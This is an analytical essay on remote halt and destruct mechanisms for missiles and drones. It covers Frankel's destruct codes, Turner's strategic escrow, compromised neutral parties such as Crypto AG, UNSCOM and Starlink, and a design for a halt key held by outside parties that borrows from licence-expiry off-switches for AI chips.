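Because of the earth's curvature, the control centre would usually have to relay the code through satellites. Frankel calculated how powerful their transmitters would need to be, assuming that the centre had to send 50 different codes six times each within ten minutes. At 32 digits per code, that makes 9,600 digits. If the transmitter were silent nine-tenths of the time, it would have 60 seconds to send them, at 160 digits a second. At this slow rate, a satellite 42,000 km from the earth's centre would need only about 12 watts. The main expense would be launching the satellites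 and fitting receivers to the warheads.

The cheapest way to disable a missile after launch would be to disarm its warhead by radio, but Russian radar would still show a warhead approaching, and Russia might retaliate before it landed. Blowing up the missile while its engines were burning would avoid this, because the missile would not yet have appeared on Russian radar. But the engines burn for only about five minutes, and finding out what had happened might take longer.

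The other possibility was to destroy the warhead in space. A conventional charge might work, but Russia could suspect a staged explosion that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore suggested detonating the warhead itself, at very low yield and near the top of its path. Satellites would detect the x-rays, which would prove that the weapon was gone. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty area of ocean, climb until radar could detect it, and broadcast its change of course.

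Finally, the control centre would need a direct line to Moscow to tell the Russians exactly where and when to look, because a harmless missile that still appears dangerous can start a war. States A and B would have a similar problem with their drones, since a drone that has obeyed a stop code may look just like one that is waiting to strike.

### Guessing the code

A 32-digit binary code has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion. A computer could broadcast all of them quickly, so Frankel proposed that the receiver accept only a limited number of attempts. An enemy with 100 attempts would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of hitting the right code. With 100 attempts at each of 1,000 missiles, each with its own code, the chance of stopping even one missile would be about 1 in 43,000.

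The limit creates a smaller problem, because someone who wanted the missile to get through could use up the attempts by sending 100 wrong codes before the real one arrived. Frankel's receiver would make this difficult by listening only at certain times and on certain frequencies, both secret and changed regularly. Digital signatures avoid the problem because they are so hard to forge that a receiver does not need to limit attempts.

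### Stealing the code

A spy could steal a code instead of guessing it. Frankel's first defence was to change the codes periodically, so that a stolen one would soon be useless. The missile would generate a new code and send it to the control centre, encrypted with a secret key that both already shared. The code and the key would be random strings of the same length. In Frankel's short example the new code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The missile compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they agree and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. The centre compares this with the key in the same way and recovers 011010, while an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the new code.

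He also proposed storing the codes in groups at separate protected sites, so that a spy at one missile field could compromise only the missiles based there. The danger is greater further up the chain of command, where one office might hold the codes for a large part of the arsenal. He therefore suggested splitting individual codes between two or more centres, with the missile combining the pieces. The system could require only *n* of the *m* pieces, so that it would still work if a centre were lost.

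The code's security depends heavily on how it is split. If each of two centres held half the digits, a spy with one half would need to guess only the other 16 binary digits, which have 65,536 possible combinations. With 100 guesses, the spy would have about a 1 in 655 chance of success. A modern threshold scheme does not have this weakness.

### The disable code

McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". None of these defences could eliminate the risk, so Frankel added a second code that would switch the receiver off.

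In peacetime and during a crisis, every missile would be able to receive its destruct code. If the president made an irrevocable decision to use nuclear weapons, the control centre would send the disable code before or after launch. The missile would then no longer respond even to a genuine destruct code, and nobody could switch the receiver back on remotely, so an enemy who had stolen every destruct code could not use them. Frankel wanted to keep the disable codes high in the chain of command, because a rogue officer with one could make his own launch impossible to stop.

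A disable code solves the owner's problem, but it would defeat the purpose of a halt key. State A's drones might carry receivers that let a neutral custodian stop them, and State B might agree to hold back because of this. If A also has a disable code, it can switch off the receivers just before it invades, and the custodian's stop code will have no effect. Frankel's missiles had to stay under their owner's control during any attack the owner intended, but that is when B would most need someone else to be able to stop A's drones.

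The halt key might still work after a real accident, such as the sun glint that set off the fighting between A and B, as long as neither side had disabled its receivers. But drones fight in seconds, so each side would be tempted to disable the receivers early in a crisis, and neither could easily check whether the other had done so. Removing the disable code would make the halt key binding again, but then a stolen halt key could leave a whole fleet defenceless during a war. No government has accepted that risk, even with a code it would keep for itself.

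### The military objection

*Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser on why American missiles had no destruct system. Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, refused to install one because the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, an early head of the command, said a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon.

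Frankel concluded that there was no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting the system on security grounds. His arithmetic answers the fear that an enemy might guess the code, but his answer to theft of the code is less complete because it relies on disabling the missiles' receivers in time. He did not intend to send the disable code straight away to missiles launched on warning, meaning after an alarm but before any enemy warhead had landed. Those receivers would stay on so that the president could cancel the attack if the alarm proved false. If the alarm was real and the enemy had the codes, it could destroy the American missiles before anyone disabled the receivers.

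Frankel thought his system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether an attack was real, which would make the threat to launch on warning more believable. But a president who thinks he can take back a launch may order one more readily. Frankel acknowledged the worry that leaders might "play chicken" with missiles in flight, though he thought the previous 40 years made it unrealistic. The worry is harder to dismiss for drones, because A and B might let their fleets fire sooner, or on weaker evidence, if they believed a custodian could always stop them.

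Retired submarine commanders gave Frankel a more practical objection, that the equipment would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links more. These are electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code, whereas the destruct equipment would let a captain fire a missile even if the president then destroyed it in flight. The Navy's weapons did not have these locks in 1990.

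### Sam Nunn and later revivals

In 1979, the physicist Richard Garwin discussed destroying missiles after launch, before Frankel made the case for it in a one-page article, *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988). Blair (1992), a study by the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, included research on "command-destruct" devices among the opportunities to reduce nuclear dangers after the Cold War.

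Sam Nunn, a former US senator, gave the idea wider publicity in *Moving Away from Doomsday*, a speech in Washington in March 2001 (Nunn, 2001). He imagined what an honest officer would tell a new president about the nuclear war plan. The officer would say that each country had more than 2,000 weapons ready to launch within minutes, and that neither could divert or destroy its missiles after launch.

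Nunn proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles, so that the government that owned a missile could destroy it before it reached a foreign target (Cole, *Strategic Weapons*, May 2001). The Bush administration was then considering missile defences, and Aviation Week's *Cheap Missile Defense* presented Nunn's idea as the quickest and least expensive option, although this was true only for missiles that their owners wanted to stop.

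Nunn's organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, then commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, according to the initiative's press release *Nunn and Turner Urge Presidents Bush and Putin to Address Nuclear Dangers*. RAND examined ten ways to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, including destroying missiles in flight. In the presentation *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the study's lead author, Mosher (2004), recommended consultations first and a system for destroying warheads in mid-flight after five to seven years.

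Mosher was more enthusiastic about putting sensors around missile silos and sending their readings to a monitoring centre in the other country. He told a seminar that he found this option particularly compelling, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003). If a radar falsely indicated an attack, the sensors could show that the silos were still closed. The rival would get information about the missiles but no power over them, which a government would probably find much easier to accept.

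The most recent of these proposals comes from John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company. They want the United States to include an abort system in Sentinel, the missile due to replace the fifty-year-old Minuteman III. A one-way radio link would let the president redirect the missile into outer space, destroy it during its ascent or disarm its warhead later. They argue that engineers can now protect such a link far better than they could when Strategic Air Command refused one. The missile would be hardest to abort in the last minute of flight, because hot gas around the falling warhead blocks radio signals until a few seconds before it explodes.

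Allen and Levin would let the president abort after an accident "or reconciliation", so their system could also call off an attack he had ordered deliberately. The codes could be entered into the missile just before launch, leaving a spy little time to steal them. This might be less useful against a rogue crew, since the crew could be the one entering the code. Allen and Levin leave out Frankel's last step, as they do not explain how Russia would know that an incoming warhead was harmless.

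### Codes for the owner alone

Nobody appears to have proposed giving the destruct codes to the other side or to a third party. Frankel thought the two superpowers might share the cost of launching relay satellites, but each would install its own package of classified circuits. Although he noted that each side would benefit if the other had a destruct system, his plan and Nunn's both left the decision to destroy a missile with its owner.

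Exchanging codes would have undermined nuclear deterrence, since either side could have struck first and then destroyed the other's retaliation in flight. The side under attack could have protected its missiles with a disable code, but then the exchanged codes could not have stopped them. Leaving the codes with a neutral state would have removed the immediate temptation to strike first, but a single theft or bribed official could have deprived both countries of their deterrent.

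### Strategic escrow

Stansfield Turner, an admiral and former CIA director, proposed a way to let Russia monitor US warheads without giving it a code. In *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie*, an article adapted from his 1997 book, he suggested that the United States remove about 1,000 nuclear warheads from its missiles and bombers and store them some distance away. Russian observers would count the warheads as they arrived, track any movement, and carry out surprise inventories. They could also check that the United States had not put other warheads on the empty missiles.

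Turner called this "strategic escrow", although the United States would keep custody of the warheads on its own soil and the Russian observers could only watch.

Under Turner's plan, the United States would begin without waiting for a treaty, hoping that Russia would follow. He modeled this on the events of September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered most short-range nuclear weapons back from ships and forward bases and Mikhail Gorbachev responded in kind almost immediately. If Russia did the same, the next step might involve 2,000 or 3,000 warheads. Each country had about 8,000 ready for use in early 1997, and Turner thought each could get down to about 1,000 within a few years. After that, Britain, France and China would have to join, and eventually all the world's warheads would be in storage under international supervision.

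Either country could take its warheads back, but the observers would raise the alarm. Turner (1998) estimated in *A New Nuclear Triad* that reassembling the weapons would probably take three to four days. Diplomats could use that time to settle the crisis.

Strategic escrow avoids the stolen-code problem because no message can disable a stored warhead. A corrupt observer might lie about the count or reveal a site's layout, but could not make the weapons fail. Owners can reverse the arrangement, as they can with a disable code, but the other side would see it happen and have days to respond. Frankel's disable code, by contrast, could work instantly and in secret.

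One weakness of the scheme is that a host might store fake warheads, though Turner expected new detection devices to deal with that. A bigger problem is that observers would know exactly where the warheads were. If every warhead went into storage, as Turner ultimately wanted, submarines would have none on board, and an attacker would need to hit only a limited number of known sites. This weakens his argument that no surprise attack could destroy enough of a nuclear force to be worth the risk, which rested partly on submarines and mobile missiles being hard to find. Countries might also use the three or four days of warning to race to reassemble weapons instead of negotiating.

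A and B could copy the plan by storing their drones' explosives well away from the border, with the other side's observers at the gate. The glint of sunlight would then not have led to an attack, because the drones would have been unarmed. But both states keep armed drones at the border because they expect to need them within seconds, and they would have to give up that readiness. If either state rearmed its drones during a crisis, the observers could not stop it.

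## Trusted outsiders who served one side

Turner's Russian observers would have worked openly for Russia, so the Americans would have known what to hide from them. An outsider is more dangerous when one state trusts it as neutral while a rival state secretly controls it. For decades American intelligence part-owned, then fully owned, a Swiss company that many governments relied on to protect their secrets. In the 1990s it also used a UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraq's security forces. SpaceX is openly American, but since 2022 it has been able to cut off satellite links that both armies in Ukraine have used.

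### A Swiss company with secret owners

Crypto AG made encryption machines for armies, embassies and spy services. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, made his fortune from a small cipher machine that American troops used in the Second World War, and later moved his company from Sweden to Switzerland. In *The intelligence coup of the century*, Greg Miller of The Washington Post (2020) draws on a classified CIA history he obtained and reports that Hagelin agreed in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other countries would get older and weaker models, and the Americans would compensate him for lost sales.

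By 1967 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, had designed all the inner workings of a new Crypto machine. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, agreed to buy Crypto for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's involvement.

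Miller puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, while Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, of the University of Warwick, say over sixty. The customers included Iran, Argentina, the Vatican, and both India and Pakistan. In the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto machines.

Switzerland's conduct elsewhere gave the customers some reason for their trust. In Korea, for example, Swiss officers had counted weapons for two hostile armies. But Crypto was a private company, and customers could not tell from its Swiss address who owned it.

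### A stream of digits that repeated

An electronic cipher machine can encrypt a message by adding a long stream of random-looking digits to it. The recipient's machine has the same settings, so it produces the same stream and subtracts it. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever designer could make the stream look endless when it repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

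In a simplified example, the stream is 385385, and the machine adds it to the message digit by digit, dropping the tens. An embassy sends 417 followed by 492, which the machine encrypts as 792 and 777. An eavesdropper who does not know the stream subtracts 792 from 777 in the same way and gets 085. This is also the difference between the two original messages, because the stream cancels out. If she knows that the embassy starts every cable with 417, she adds 085 and reads 492.

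The real weaknesses were much harder to spot than a stream that repeats after three digits. Two embassies could use the machines to exchange messages that an ordinary thief could not read. Crypto sold secure models to friendly governments and weakened ones to everybody else. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes break them in seconds instead of months.

Some of the victims were taking part in negotiations. In 1978 the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David while the NSA read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo. A year later Iranian militants seized 52 American hostages, and Algeria passed messages between Washington and Tehran. Iran and Algeria used Crypto machines. Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, told Miller that he could answer roughly 85 percent of President Carter's questions about Iran's reactions.

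The Algerians could have been honest and fair to both sides and still have exposed one side's thinking to the other, because the equipment they had bought was compromised. A custodian of military secrets would have the same problem.

The Soviet Union and China, Washington's main rivals, avoided the trap because they suspected Crypto's ties to the West and never bought from it. Two rivals who want a custodian can't protect themselves this way, because they have to trust a third party.

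Other customers had grounds for suspicion too. In 1986 President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages in a speech about the bombing of a Berlin disco, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who didn't know the equipment was rigged, and held him for nine months. The BND left the operation in 1993 because it feared exposure, but the CIA bought its share and continued until 2018. Crypto had secret owners for 48 years, and for about half of that time its customers could have read in the press that something was wrong.

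### What Swiss intelligence knew

In 2020 the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated the Crypto AG affair. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), shows that one part of the Swiss state kept the secret from another.

After Bühler came home, the Swiss federal police tried to find out who owned the company. In 1994 they interviewed him and 20 current or former employees, directors and advisers. Two described tampering with machines, and the others knew only rumours. The police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money behind it, and closed their inquiry in May 1995 without establishing who the owner was.

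Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto and that the company exported machines with weak encryption, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence services behind the company. The service wanted to read messages sent on these machines itself, so it collected technical details and customer lists. Later it obtained this information with American consent.

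Only the head of the service and one or two others knew the secret at any one time. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused to accept a written note about it, and the defence minister learned of the connection only in August 2019. At least one earlier minister may have known. According to the CIA history, a member of parliament on Crypto's board told Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister in the 1990s. Villiger told the committee that he had probably talked to the man about Crypto but did not remember hearing who owned it, and the committee could not establish what was said.

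The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto's activities because their intelligence service had cooperated with the Americans by mutual agreement. It considered the cooperation legal but thought it wrong that ministers had not known. Switzerland also gained from it. According to Swissinfo, the Swiss broadcaster's international service, committee member Philippe Bauer called the eavesdropping a service to the country, especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages.

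The committee warned that foreign intelligence services may want to use Swiss companies because other countries see Switzerland as neutral. Under the law in force in 2020, Swiss intelligence could still take part in such an operation. The committee asked the government to decide in which cases ministers would have to approve one.

The governments that Crypto deceived said little in public. Swissinfo suggests that complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. Their silence may have spared Switzerland some embarrassment, but it is poor evidence that they still trusted the country.

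### Inspectors who needed intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had lost the war and had to cooperate if it wanted an end to sanctions. Unlike the two sides in Korea, it had no say in who the inspectors were.

Governments lent the commission many of its staff. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led the commission until 1997, said in an interview for *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000) that the Security Council had wanted an efficient operation, not a permanent bureaucracy. Everyone signed a contract with the same obligations as other UN field staff. But experts on loan still had careers to return to at home, sometimes in intelligence agencies.

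The commission had no intelligence section, and Iraq was hiding things from it. Inspectors who saw only what Iraq declared would have learned as little as the neutral teams in North Korea. The commission's inspectors succeeded because of outside intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. Their success had "always depended on intelligence", according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992). TIME reported in January 1999 that the United States had lent the commission a U-2 spy plane and crew, and that about 40 other countries had also helped.

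In 1995 a senior Iraqi general, Hussein Kamel, defected and explained how Iraq concealed its weapons programmes. The units that moved the hidden material also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who eavesdropped on them to find weapons would also learn about his security and movements.

They decided to listen anyway. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former American marine, obtained radio scanners from Israel, and the inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. British analysts went through thousands of hours of tape, about 99 percent of it useless. In March 1998 American agents entered Baghdad as part of the commission's team and hid automatic listening devices there, which sent what they picked up to the NSA in Maryland by satellite.

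By then the commission had lost control of the intelligence being collected. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans passed the parts that concerned disarmament to the commission's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that the United States had monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces on and off for nearly three years. Officials confirmed the basic facts, but the details remain uncertain. Vest and Madsen (1999) pointed out that one newspaper reported a single CIA spy installing a device, while *Time* reported several agents from a different agency planting bugs.

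### Antennas in the camera system

A second operation came to light in March 1999. Three years earlier, the commission had installed equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. The American technicians who set up the system also hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation differed from the earlier eavesdropping because the commission did not know about the antennas and the messages had nothing to do with its job of finding banned weapons. Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied any knowledge of it.

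The story relied on documents and unnamed US officials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support the commission, but would not comment on whether it had kept the commission uninformed. Ritter went further in a book that year, writing that the CIA had placed spies among the inspectors since 1992, as Shenon (1999) reported in *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years*. He also suggested that nine CIA men on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt against Saddam in June 1996. Ritter's book did not prove all of this, and by the time it was published he had fallen out badly with the Clinton administration.

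Ekeus is a stronger witness because he had led the mission for six years and wanted strict inspections. In 2002, according to BBC News, he told Swedish Radio that the United States had sought information about how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam was. His 1999 denial concerned the hidden antennas, so it does not contradict this account. Iraq sent the UN a copy of an article about his remarks from the Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002).

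American officials could reasonably defend the operation the commission knew about. UN resolutions called on member states to give it intelligence, and the inspectors had asked for help. Iraq had chosen to use the same units to hide weapons and protect its president. One American spy asked TIME whether the listeners were "supposed to put our fingers in our ears" when they heard something else of interest. But none of this justified hiding antennas from the commission, or required the United States to keep intelligence it had gathered in the UN's name and use it for its own purposes.

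### How the mission ended

Iraq had long called the commission "a den of American spies" (Deen, 1999). Iraq stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring in October. The inspectors left in December, immediately before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) reports that one of the main targets was a place where Saddam slept. The bombs also hit the headquarters of the security organisation that the inspectors had been listening to and the home of the man in charge of concealment, according to a Boston Globe article republished by the Global Policy Forum.

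US officials conceded that the devices had picked up details of possible targets, but said they had helped "only moderately" because the United States was watching Iraq in many other ways. That may be true, but an Iraqi officer could hardly have known which targets had been chosen using information from the inspections, and he had good reason to suspect that all of them had.

Iraq had in effect expelled the inspectors before the spying stories appeared, so the stories did not end the inspections, but they made it much harder to restart them. Butler insisted that his team had "absolutely not" helped anyone to spy, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), but a month later he announced that he would leave when his term ended. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that some UN officials feared the scandal would damage disarmament work in other countries.

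In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that the relationship with intelligence agencies "should be one-way only", according to the Acronym Institute. That December the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors would work directly for the UN. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but get none back. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, attributes the change partly to the allegations of spying and bias. It also records Ekeus's complaint that the Council had dissolved arguably the most successful inspection regime in disarmament history.

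According to *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004), Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, thought Iraq had a valid fear that inspectors would report its conventional weapons to foreign intelligence agencies, which could then target them. He therefore wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear proliferation, objected that inspectors often learned more by sharing. If they found a machine tool with a possible military use, for example, they could ask the country that made it who had bought it. Blix's rule gave up some of this help to make the inspectors more credible.

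Iraq did not let the new inspectors in until November 2002, almost four years after the old team left. When Iranian officials said in 2021 that nuclear inspections were a cover for spying, they could point to Iraq, where a similar charge had been partly true.

### Starlink over Ukraine

Crypto and the inspectors gave the United States information, whereas SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, has something closer to a halt key. Its Starlink network uses thousands of satellites to provide internet access through small portable dishes. Musk switched on the service in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, after a public appeal from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital affairs. Ukrainian troops soon used it to command units, direct artillery and steer drones.

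SpaceX was not a custodian, because Russia and Ukraine never agreed to make it one. But it could cut off service to an area or a single terminal much faster than either army could find a replacement, and it was based in the United States, which was arming Ukraine but not fighting in the war.

In 2022 SpaceX refused to extend Starlink coverage to the sea around Crimea, where Ukrainian drone boats were trying to attack the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered his engineers to turn coverage off. Musk replied that it had never been on, and that he had turned down an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk also said that US sanctions prevented the company from serving Crimea without government approval.

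It is less certain that Musk actually cut off service. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had told SpaceX to shut down coverage in late September 2022 in areas that included parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was advancing. It cited three people familiar with the order. At least 100 terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said that troops lost contact with each other and failed to surround Russian forces at Beryslav, although Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In October 2022, about 1,300 Ukrainian terminals lost service in a payment dispute, according to CNN.

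Musk said he was worried about escalation, and Isaacson wrote that Musk feared an attack on Crimea might lead to nuclear war. States A and B would want a custodian for much the same reason. But only Ukraine's army depended on Starlink in 2022, so Musk could restrain only Ukraine. Restricting service would therefore have favoured Russia even if the company had no sympathy for either side.

Ukraine could do little quickly except appeal to Musk or to Washington. Other satellite services could not replace tens of thousands of Starlink terminals. Over time, Ukraine's allies gained some influence by paying for Starlink. The Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX in 2023, and Poland has paid about $50 million a year. The American government might also have used the threat of a cutoff for its own ends. Reuters reported in February 2025 that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off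 Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on minerals. Musk said this was false. The following month he wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned the system off, then added that he would never do so.

### Shutting out Russian terminals

By early 2024, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russian troops were also using Starlink, with terminals obtained through middlemen. By January 2026 they were attaching terminals to attack drones, which let operators steer the drones deep inside Ukraine. SpaceX could not shut off service in the areas where this happened without also cutting off Ukrainian troops, who were using the same satellites a few kilometres away.

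Fedorov, who had become defence minister that month, worked out a solution with SpaceX. The company first blocked terminals moving at the speed of a drone in flight. In early February, Ukraine drew up a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through the army and civilians through government offices, and SpaceX disconnected the terminals in Ukraine that were not on the list.

Russian military bloggers complained that units at the front had lost their communications. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not registered their privately bought terminals. In mid-February Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to an AFP analysis of maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute linked the counterattacks to Russia's loss of Starlink. Russia was also restricting Telegram, an app its own troops relied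 on, so losing Starlink was probably not the only cause.

Russia could try to get around the list or do without the service. Ukrainian officials said Russia was offering Ukrainians money to register terminals and pressuring prisoners' families to do so. Its troops could fall back on cables, radio relays and Russian satellites, all of which are slower or harder to use at the front. In 2022 a Russian diplomat warned at the UN that commercial satellites might become legitimate targets, but destroying thousands of them would be very difficult and might bring the United States into the war.

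The list turned Starlink access into something like a renewable permission, since a terminal works only as long as SpaceX accepts it. SpaceX and Ukraine's army decided together who was on the list. They had good reasons to exclude Russia, which was the invader and had no right to the service, but no state would accept an outsider that let its enemy help decide who had access.

Cutting off Starlink also stops only weapons that need a remote human operator. A's and B's drones would keep shooting if they lost their satellite link, and their owners might no longer be able to call them off.

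### The supposed switch in the F-35

When the United States briefly stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence in March 2025, European politicians and commentators asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The US office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch, the Belgian and Swiss authorities also rejected the idea, and nobody has produced public evidence of one. But the aircraft's dependence on the United States is well documented. Most buyers rely on American software updates, spare parts from a shared supply system, and data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. Without these, an F-35 could still take off, but over the following weeks and months it would become less effective and harder to keep flying. A government could put a lot of pressure on an ally by withholding them, but it could not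 stop a battle that had already begun.

### Hidden ownership, borrowed access and open partiality

Examining the equipment protected against hidden ownership better than investigating the owner. The Swiss police interviewed 21 people and never found out who owned Crypto. But Swiss specialists could examine the designs of machines built in their own country, and they kept weak ones out of government use or repaired them. Two rivals could similarly insist on the right to take a custodian's equipment apart.

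A secretly copied halt key would be harder to discover than the Crypto operation. Crypto's owners had to read messages and act on them for the operation to be useful, and this was how Reagan gave Iran a clue. Someone with a copied key could do nothing for 20 years and then use it on the first day of a war.

The UN commission was vulnerable because it needed help, and a custodian of a halt key could face the same problem. The custodian would have to know whether an attack was real, and few neutral states have the satellites and radars to find out. If it relied on a major power's equipment, that power could influence its decision by choosing what to show it. Blix's one-way rule would keep the custodian from leaking secrets but would not protect it from selective or false information.

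Russia's mistake was to rely on SpaceX's service when the company's government was openly on the other side. Inspecting the company could not have helped, because it was not hiding this. A state can prepare for an openly partial outsider by keeping a second system or by not using the outsider's service. It could not do this with a halt key meant to stop its whole fleet, because any backup that kept the drones fighting would defeat the key's purpose.

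## How a halt key held by outsiders would work

Engineers have already designed several parts of a halt key for other purposes. One part, a signing key that people from several countries help to guard, has protected the internet since 2010. Suppose States A and B each have 300 armed drones near their border and give a halt key to five outside holders. The states would have to agree on when the holders may use the key, what it does inside each drone, how to keep it safe and how to restart the drones.

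### Deciding when to halt

The simplest rule would let either state ask for a halt at any time. The holders would only have to check that the request was genuine, which their computers could do at once. But A could then attack, seize a hill and ask for a halt before B struck back. To prevent this, the holders could first judge whether the fighting had begun by mistake. In the sun-glint clash, though, they would have had less than a minute to do so.

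A and B could compromise by letting each state demand, say, two ten-minute halts a year without giving a reason. A longer halt would need the consent of three holders. Ten minutes might be enough for A's staff to find the faulty sensor reading and tell B. But A might also use the halt to send tanks forward while B's drones were idle, so the holders would need the power to end a halt early.

The two states would also have to define a halt. A drone that switched off completely in flight would crash, perhaps into a town. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a "baseline ruleset", a limited set of functions that an AI chip keeps when its licence expires. Similarly, a halted drone could still be able to fly home and land, but not to fire. A might want an exception for drones that shoot down incoming missiles, and B would then have to trust A's account of which drones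 those were.

### Sending a stop or withholding permission

A stop code fails if an enemy jams it, and A could also block it by shielding its own drones' antennas. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* likewise argues that an AI chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any stop signal, so the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a switch of this kind. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition. When the power comes on, a circuit has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences, which signs the number and returns it. The circuit checks the signature, raises its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation, stopping when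 the allowance reaches zero. Each licence has to match a new random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up only about 0.5 percent of a large AI chip.

A drone's receiver could count down minutes instead of operations. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes, and a drone renews its permission just before the holders decide to refuse any more. At 180 km/h, the drone could travel up to 30 km before it had to stop attacking. A one-minute permission would reduce this to 3 km, and a ten-second permission to 500 metres.

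Ten-minute permissions are clearly too long for a clash that spreads in one minute, but shorter permissions make jamming more effective. If A's drones needed a new permission every minute, B could disarm them by blocking their radio for a minute, and could time its attack to match. The problem is less serious for data centres, because stopping one for an afternoon loses money, while stopping a fleet for that long could lose a war. Petrie suggests data-centre licences that last for days, which would give operators time to repair a broken connection or even bring a licence to the site on a storage device.

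| Event | Stop code | Renewable permission |
|---|---|---|
| The owner blocks the holders' signals | Drones keep attacking | Drones stop when their permission ends |
| An enemy jams the signals | Nobody can stop the drones | Drones stop, perhaps during an attack on them |
| The holders cannot be reached | No halt is possible | Both fleets stop |
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can halt the fleets | The thief can keep them fighting |
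| The holders order a halt | Drones stop within seconds if the message arrives | Drones stop when their current permission ends |

A and B could combine the two designs, using a stop code for speed and a permission that expires after about an hour to stop the drones of an owner who blocked the code. Jamming would then have to last much longer to disarm a fleet, but a cheat would have up to an hour to use its drones after the other side's had stopped. They could instead give each drone enough permission at take-off for its whole flight. B could not then disarm A's drones in flight by jamming, but the holders could only prevent new launches.

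The receiver might also count shots. With an allowance of one shot each, A's drones could answer a real attack even while B was jamming them, and an exchange would total at most 600 shots. But neither state would want to enter a real war with one shot per drone.

### Making a key that neither side controls

Someone has to create the signing key without keeping a copy. Chaum (1979), in *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, proposed doing this inside a "vault", a computer in a small safe-like container. His main example was banking, but he had in mind groups that distrusted each other, as A and B do.

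An unsealed vault holds no secrets, so experts from both states could inspect it freely. Once they had sealed it, the vault would generate a private key that nobody had seen, using a physically random process, and display the matching public key on the outside. If anyone tried to break in, the vault would erase its contents.

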